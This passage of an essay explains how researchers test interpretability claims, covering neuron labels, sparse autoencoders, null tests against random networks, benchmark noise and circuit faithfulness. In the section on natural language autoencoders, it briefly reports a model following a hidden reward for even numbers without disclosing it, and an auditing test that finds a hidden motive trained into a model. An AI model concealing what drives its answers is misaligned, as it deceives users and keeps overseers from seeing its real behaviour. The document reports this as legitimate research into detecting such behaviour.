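Suppose a neuron fires on 100 tokens in some body of text, its label is true of 200 tokens, and 60 tokens belong to both groups. If we treat the label as a prediction of where the neuron fires, then

precision = 60 / 200 = 0.3

recall = 60 / 100 = 0.6

Precision is the share of the label's tokens on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's activity that the label covers. The 20 strongest activations may all fit the label, because the 40 tokens that don't fit may all have weaker activations. The 140 tokens where the label applies but the neuron is inactive would not appear in any list of activations.

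Top examples also depend on which texts researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an older Google language model whose last layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They called these numbers neurons, though the numbers are more like entries of a residual stream than MLP neurons. The Quora questions with the highest values for neuron 221 were about what songs meant. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described events. The top sentences from novels were about characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who searched only one of these collections would have written a confident label that missed the patterns in the other two.

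To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both readers of a set found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Top examples for randomly chosen directions also had patterns 82% of the time, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a particular role.

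Bolukbasi and colleagues think the illusion has several causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours with a common theme. Each collection of text occupies its own region, so the theme changes with the collection. People are also quick to see patterns, and one reader found almost three times as many patterns per set of sentences as another.

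For 23 to 30% of pairs of a word and a neuron, the word became steadily more or less common within a single collection as the neuron's value rose. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but a reader can't identify them from one collection's top examples.

### Precision, recall and causal tests

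OpenAI's highest-scoring labels did poorly when Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured their precision and recall in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and write sentences containing them, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, then used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the label covered those tokens. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed mistakes.

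The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the examples their labels covered, and half of the tokens that activated them fell outside the labels. The labels carried information, since their combined score was 0.56 with the right neurons and zero with random ones. But within this group, labels with higher scores from GPT-4 had no better precision and recall.

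High scores were possible because OpenAI calculated them from only ten passages, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the error affects the score only if "2001" turns up. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

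1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The label would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

Some errors suggest what the neurons were responding to. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another, with a label about small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "major" and "enormous". In most cases, though, the activations that the label didn't cover formed a coherent concept unrelated to it, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

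Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, but weak activations may not matter. A higher threshold might well improve recall, but it could not improve precision, because the neuron would fire on no more of the label's examples than before.

Even an accurate label doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron. Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If neurons with labels about years carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places, names and a few other concepts, which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels.

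Changing a single neuron did not change the answer on any task tested, so the researchers changed groups of neurons. On most tasks, the neurons whose labels best matched the concept had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had much larger effects than those chosen by label or at random. So some neurons in these layers did affect the answers, but the labels were of little help in finding them. This is strong evidence against using the labels to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that any single label is wrong. Several neurons may carry the same information, in which case changing a few of them might have no visible effect.

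Later researchers still automated labelling but changed how they graded the labels. *FADE* (2025) combines four measures, including how well a label separates the inputs that activate a part from those that don't, and whether the part has the effect the label implies. It found that methods based on a single measure, such as simulated activations, often produced incomplete or misleading labels. Larger labelling models and more examples improved the labels.

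Researchers have also tried to make the wording of labels more exact. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain "related to", and Huang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free prose with a structured language. It tests each label by generating new texts from it, which penalises overly broad labels. It also checks the label against texts known to activate the latent, which penalises overly narrow ones.

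Tests like these can show that a reasonable-looking label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for the latents of many SAEs. One latent had a label about web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it. It responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents these cases to show the advantages of a new labelling method, so they can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are.

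### What a part does to the output

OpenAI's labels described only the inputs that activate a neuron. OpenAI noted in its announcement that a neuron firing on full stops might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or might be counting sentences. Sharkey and colleagues treat what activates a part of a network and how that part affects the rest as separate things to explain. The two can be very different. Llama's "John" neuron, for example, has unrelated inputs but a single output.

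*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a feature fires mainly on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. A reader who knew only what it fires on, or only what it promotes, would not expect it to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

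They tested two ways of labelling a part by its output. The cheaper one takes the vector v that the part adds to the residual stream and passes it straight through the model's last step, which scores the possible next tokens:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the matrix that produces the scores. The entries of w show which tokens the part promotes or suppresses, and a language model writes a label from the tokens with the most extreme entries. This takes a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out the part's effects through later layers. The other method includes those effects because it sets the part's activation to a high value while the model reads random text, then records which tokens become more or less likely.

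Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared these labels with ordinary ones based on top examples. To test whether a label described the part's inputs, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the part according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first group. To test whether the label described the part's outputs, they steered the model with the part and with two random others, and a language model had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label.

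For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, labels based on top examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time and labels based on promoted tokens passed 56.5%, compared with a third for guessing. The labels based on top examples did better on the input test. Giving the labelling model both kinds of evidence generally produced the best results on both tests, so a useful catalogue entry needs to describe both inputs and outputs. Labels based on outputs also helped the researchers find texts that activated latents previously thought to be dead.

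The input test is fairly easy to pass. The neuron in the worked example fires on only 30% of the tokens its label covers. If it stays inactive on the five neutral sentences, it passes by firing in at least one of the other five, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The output test is also easy in one respect, because a label only has to fit better than two random alternatives. Even so, the labels based on top examples failed it about half the time, so they are an unreliable guide for steering a model.

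### Turning activations into text

All these methods give each part a fixed label. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't use a list of parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe the whole residual stream at one token and one layer in a few short paragraphs.

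A natural language autoencoder has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, takes an activation vector h and writes a text. The reconstructor, R, takes only that text and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

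FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average.

Untrained verbalisers wrote nonsense, so the researchers began with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse, reaching an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, and the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss does not reward truth or clarity. The texts sound like plausible accounts of a model's thinking partly because the initial examples did, so their plausibility is weak evidence that they are right.

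The two halves might, for example, have developed a private code that carried the information in odd word choices. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited the texts to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break the verbaliser's text mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Other attempts came out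 garbled.

Steering of this kind might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence that the text described something the model was using, though the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

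The texts have also led to discoveries that people could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Researchers then suspected, and found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated investigator tried to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. When it had no access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools.

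The main weakness is that the texts contain many false statements. One text about the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check individual claims against the input, claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, so a high FVE does not guarantee that a given sentence is true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to sort true claims from false ones.

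The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which also makes the method impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens. A more basic difficulty is that readers can check its claims about the input by reading the input, but have no similar record for checking its claims about what the model is doing with that input. Because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, it may add reasonable guesses that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the texts mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other means.

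## What random networks and random dictionaries score

A high label score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same method would score where there is nothing to find. Researchers can find out with a null test, in which they run the whole analysis on something that lacks what they are looking for, such as a network with random weights. If the score hardly drops, the original score is weak evidence that they found anything. Sean Eddy proposed a null test for the genome, measuring how much random DNA would look functional. The second of the four premises, that entries are facts about the network, depends on similar tests for neural networks.

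### The dead salmon and the saliency maps

The best-known null test comes from neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested whether the signal in each voxel (a small block of the scan) differed between the photographs and rest, and accepted differences that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tests. They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

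A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass this threshold by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. All the major software packages could make this correction, yet about a quarter of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not report using it. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

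*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is an influential early example in AI. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect how a network classifies it. For a very simple network, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one kind of map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so replacing the weights with random numbers changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of real networks, either all together or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods still produced plausible maps from the randomised networks. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures that looked like saliency maps.

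*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a null test can also mislead. When a picture contains only one object, the saliency maps of many different networks may follow its outline. The study used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original test, highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

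### Dictionaries for untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a null test, on several random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. The others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and some of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained models with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

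A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the label. The score was the probability that a correctly marked text would get a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' finding that label scores separated their trained one-layer model from a random one.

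Label scores also did not reflect large differences between dictionaries. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model that could use only four latents at a time. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the label scores stayed about the same.

The latents of trained and random models did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation:

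H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token t. A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

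A label can make a latent that detects one word seem to represent a concept. In a model whose layers had random weights, the top examples for one latent in layer 24 all contained the word "tasks". Its label described tasks, responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional setting. A reader might conclude from this label that the model had a concept of work, but the latent could be detecting only the word "tasks".

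Random networks may get good scores because they preserve patterns in the text. Suppose the activations are x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are present in new directions, and an SAE can still be used to look for them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps could preserve this structure and perhaps add to it, but they did not establish whether preserving or adding structure matters more in language models.

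Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show SAEs learning anything extra from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing extra. An SAE might also be describing a random network correctly, since keeping different words apart is a simple kind of computation. One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the labelling method explained part of them. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare the way most words are.

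### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare with a dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, which matched the total number of features and the number in each activation.

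In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which allows an average of 20 active latents per input, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, allows exactly 20 on every input and recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit makes training less likely to settle on a different way of representing the same activations.

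In the other, more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, fewer than 300 of the 3,200, and almost all of those were among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences and the rarest half for less than 1%, so an SAE can miss the rarest half with hardly any effect on its reconstruction error.

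The test may be harder than the real problem in one way, because about 20 features share 100 dimensions, whereas the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B typically used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. But the artificial features occur independently, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that the correlations in real networks would make recovery harder. They also ran the four designs on another artificial benchmark that includes correlations. TopK again did best, and the other three reconstructed well but recovered features poorly. These results are strong evidence that explained variance cannot show how many features a dictionary has found. The share that SAEs recover from real models could be higher or lower than 9%.

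### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only some of their parts. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
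- The soft-frozen decoder can change each direction, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more, an angle of about 37 degrees.
- The frozen encoder keeps random detection patterns, and training adjusts only the thresholds for activation and the decoder.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each SAE, then used each label to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of the texts did, so guessing scores 0.5. The SAE with the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.90.

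Probing measures whether a single latent can detect a known property of a text, such as its language or whether a review is positive. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces latents on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A perfect edit would change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

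These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the baselines match the ordinary SAE, scoring 0.69 against its 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against its 0.72 on editing. But those two scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder came closest to the SAE on probing, but its editing score was not far above that of an edit that did nothing. The soft-frozen decoder was best at editing but worse than the frozen decoder at probing.

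In the paper's own statistical tests, across three layers in two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In two of the three layers, there was little effect for the editing test to measure, and even ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One baseline in those layers explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but still scored 0.485 for editing.

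How damaging the label result is depends on which part of the SAE was random. A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder could still learn, so good labels are less surprising than they would be for a completely random dictionary. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of labels. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, but that is still a considerable number of convincing labels for untrained detection patterns.

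A large dictionary can also do well at probing just because it is large. Someone who searches 73,728 latents for the one that best detects positive reviews will probably find a fairly good one, even if the directions are random. This is similar to testing the salmon's many voxels, except that a random direction can carry real information because the activations do.

Korznikov and colleagues criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say explicitly that they are not judging SAEs in general. If a random dictionary scores well on a test, a good score doesn't show that an ordinary dictionary found real features, though the ordinary dictionary may still contain them. They recommend running the same baselines with every new design. A design that clearly beat these baselines would have better evidence in its favour.

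### How reliable the benchmarks are

Small gaps between scores can also come from noise in the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation s, two single scores must differ by about

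2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before one can be 95% confident that the difference is more than noise. For probing with one latent, this threshold is 0.035, slightly more than the gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' best baseline and their ordinary SAE. They averaged three runs, which makes their comparison somewhat more precise. For label scores the threshold is 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues measured those only once, but if their version of the test is about as noisy, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real.

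Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Probing scores using 16 latents at a time had a rank correlation of up to 0.87 with the quality of the directions. Random dictionaries can therefore score fairly high on a test that still ranks better dictionaries above worse ones. Chanin could not check label scores or the editing test this way, because both need real language.

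Two other tests in the collection did badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents most associated with being male. At its standard setting, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the latents for one category impairs detection of only that category. At its standard setting, its scores barely correlated with the quality of the directions. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, dictionaries scored lower on both tests the longer they were trained.

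The tests were especially poor at distinguishing the small design changes that researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. On several tests, including the usual version of probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it separated the variants poorly. Researchers who compare designs using a single run of each may therefore choose one because of its seed.

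### Information that random networks inherit

A random language model is unlike a dead salmon in one important way. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, whereas a random network's activations depend on the text it reads. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a network's activations, on trained networks and on 100 random versions of each. They then calculated

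p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (number of random versions + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Every layer of the trained language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than random versions of the network, though the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random versions. Much of this information is already in the words. Someone can guess a review's verdict from the word "terrible" alone, and a random network mostly keeps "terrible" distinct from other words.

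In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Pythia's trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Comparing the result with guessing would make all the geographical information appear to come from the layers, but most of it was already in the embeddings. Méloux and colleagues therefore focus on how much the trained network improves on the random one.

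The right baseline depends on the claim. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers tests what the trained layers add. Randomising the embeddings too removes what they learned, but each word still gets the same vector every time it appears. Heap and colleagues also ran a control without this consistency, and its label scores fell almost to chance. Their results suggest that many labels depend on little more than the same word being represented the same way each time.

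### Explanations as statistical estimates

Comparing a finding with random networks is only the beginning of what Méloux and colleagues propose. They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial, and to report its uncertainty. This requires stating which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

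L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet", the questions might be how likely it is to write "are" after someone changes various neurons. The allowed explanations might be small groups of neurons, and D might be the difference in the predicted probability of "are".

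If even the best allowed explanation has a large error, researchers are considering the wrong kind of explanation. This could happen with SAEs if the features of a network are not directions. If several explanations have the same low error, as often happens with circuits, the data do not determine which is right. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them. More data of the same kind would not help researchers choose between them, but asking further questions might, especially about what the network does after an intervention.

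Under the proposal, researchers could report a dictionary's total of 32,768 latents along with how many recur across seeds, how much that number varies, and how many labels score better than those from a random network. Most of this is feasible even for large models. Twenty random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some baselines, such as shuffling the labels on the data, require no new network.

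Méloux and colleagues argue that better methods would not remove the need for a statistical framework, because many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, were themselves statistical. Scientists can also narrow the choice between equally accurate explanations by comparing their simplicity and other virtues, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend, but two explanations may be equally simple. Under a statistical framework, researchers could still pick questions that favour the explanation they prefer, though they would have to state those questions, so readers could see the choice.

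Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. By that standard, researchers need error bars and random baselines if they offer a catalogue's length as evidence that they understand the network, but not if they use the catalogue only to decide what to test next.

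## Circuits and the interventions that test them

Even accurate labels for real, stable parts would not explain how the parts work together. The third premise is that catalogue entries combine into an account of behaviour, and circuits are the most direct attempt to combine them. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose researchers propose a circuit for how a model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They first need a score for the behaviour, F. The usual choice is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", averaged over many sentences. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. A difference of 4 means that the model considers "are" about 55 times as likely as "is". The researchers then ablate everything outside the circuit,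 measure F again and calculate

faithfulness = [F(circuit) − F(baseline)] / [F(full model) − F(baseline)]

The baseline is the score with the circuit ablated along with the rest of the model. If the circuit scores 3.5, the baseline 0.5 and the full model 4.0, faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or about 0.86.

Faithfulness scores can fall far outside the expected range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the answer more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against that answer.

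A circuit can also be perfectly faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one of them would measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. A circuit C is complete if it keeps behaving like the full model M when researchers knock the same parts, K, out of both:

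incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The difference between the scores of C without K and M without K should be small for every choice of K. In the imaginary model, suppose that the score is 4 with either circuit alone and 0 with neither. If K is the whole circuit that the researcher found, C without K scores 0 but M without K still scores 4, so the test shows that C leaves out the other circuit.

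A circuit is minimal if it has no idle parts. For every part v, there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

minimality of v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

The definition includes K because a circuit may contain two copies of the same mechanism, in which case removing part of one copy changes nothing until the other is gone.

### Testing what the parts compute

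Faithfulness measures whether a set of parts is enough to produce a behaviour, but not what the parts do. To test that, researchers need a hypothesis about the algorithm the parts carry out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when a simple algorithm is an accurate simplification of a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same result as making the matching change inside the network.

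Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first adds a and b, stores the sum in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations of the group. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but give the group the activations from the second run.
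4. Make the same change in the algorithm. The stored sum becomes 9 and c is still 3, so the answer is 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis passes one test. If the group stored only the second number, the network would output 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, and if the group had no role in the sum, the output would stay at 6. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

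*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method of the same name for testing a hypothesis about a network. The method replaces activations in ways that should not affect the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is true. When the adding network is given 1, 2 and 3, the group could take its activations from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as 0, 3 and 8. The neurons that carry c could take theirs from any input whose third number is 3, and neurons that the hypothesis does not mention could take theirs from any input. After all these replacements, the network should still output 6. If the group stored only the second number, taking its activations from 0, 3 and 8 would change the output to 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

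Researchers then apply the same reasoning to the parts that feed into the group, and so on back to the input. The full version of the method treats every path through the network separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes this as often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Both methods require researchers to guess the algorithm and where the network might carry it out. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who guess wrong may miss structure that is there. They can also credit the network with an algorithm it does not run. If the "group of neurons" can be any function of the activations, however complicated, that function can compute the algorithm itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange intervention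 accuracies above 80% in networks with random weights. Allowing only simple functions avoids this problem, but researchers would then miss anything that a network stores in a more complicated form.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

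GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which pick out certain earlier tokens and copy information from them to a later one. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that mattered most for the answer, then the heads those depended on. They replaced one head's activations at a time with those from a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change reach only the parts of the model they were testing.

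The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together they find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Four inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of three "name mover" heads from "John" to "Mary". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Two more heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

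Wang and colleagues then checked the roles they had assigned by simulating each name mover attending to a single name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with below 20% for an average head.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when the researchers replaced activations outside it with their averages. Every head passed the minimality test, though some accounted for only about 1% of the score. The circuit did worse on the completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and compares the results. The two stayed close when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left their logit differences 3.09 apart, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Those sets mixed heads from several classes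 and had no obvious meaning, so the account left out part of how the model did the task.

The best evidence for the account is a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause. Woodward holds that explanations should answer what-if questions of this kind. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do with them. Their circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP block after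 the first layer.

### The same circuit under different tests

The 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then scored the indirect-object circuit in several ways, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen.

Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads. Replacing only the individual connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average over many lowered the scores, as did ablating heads at every token instead of only at the tokens where the circuit does not use them. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below zero. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well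 above 100%.

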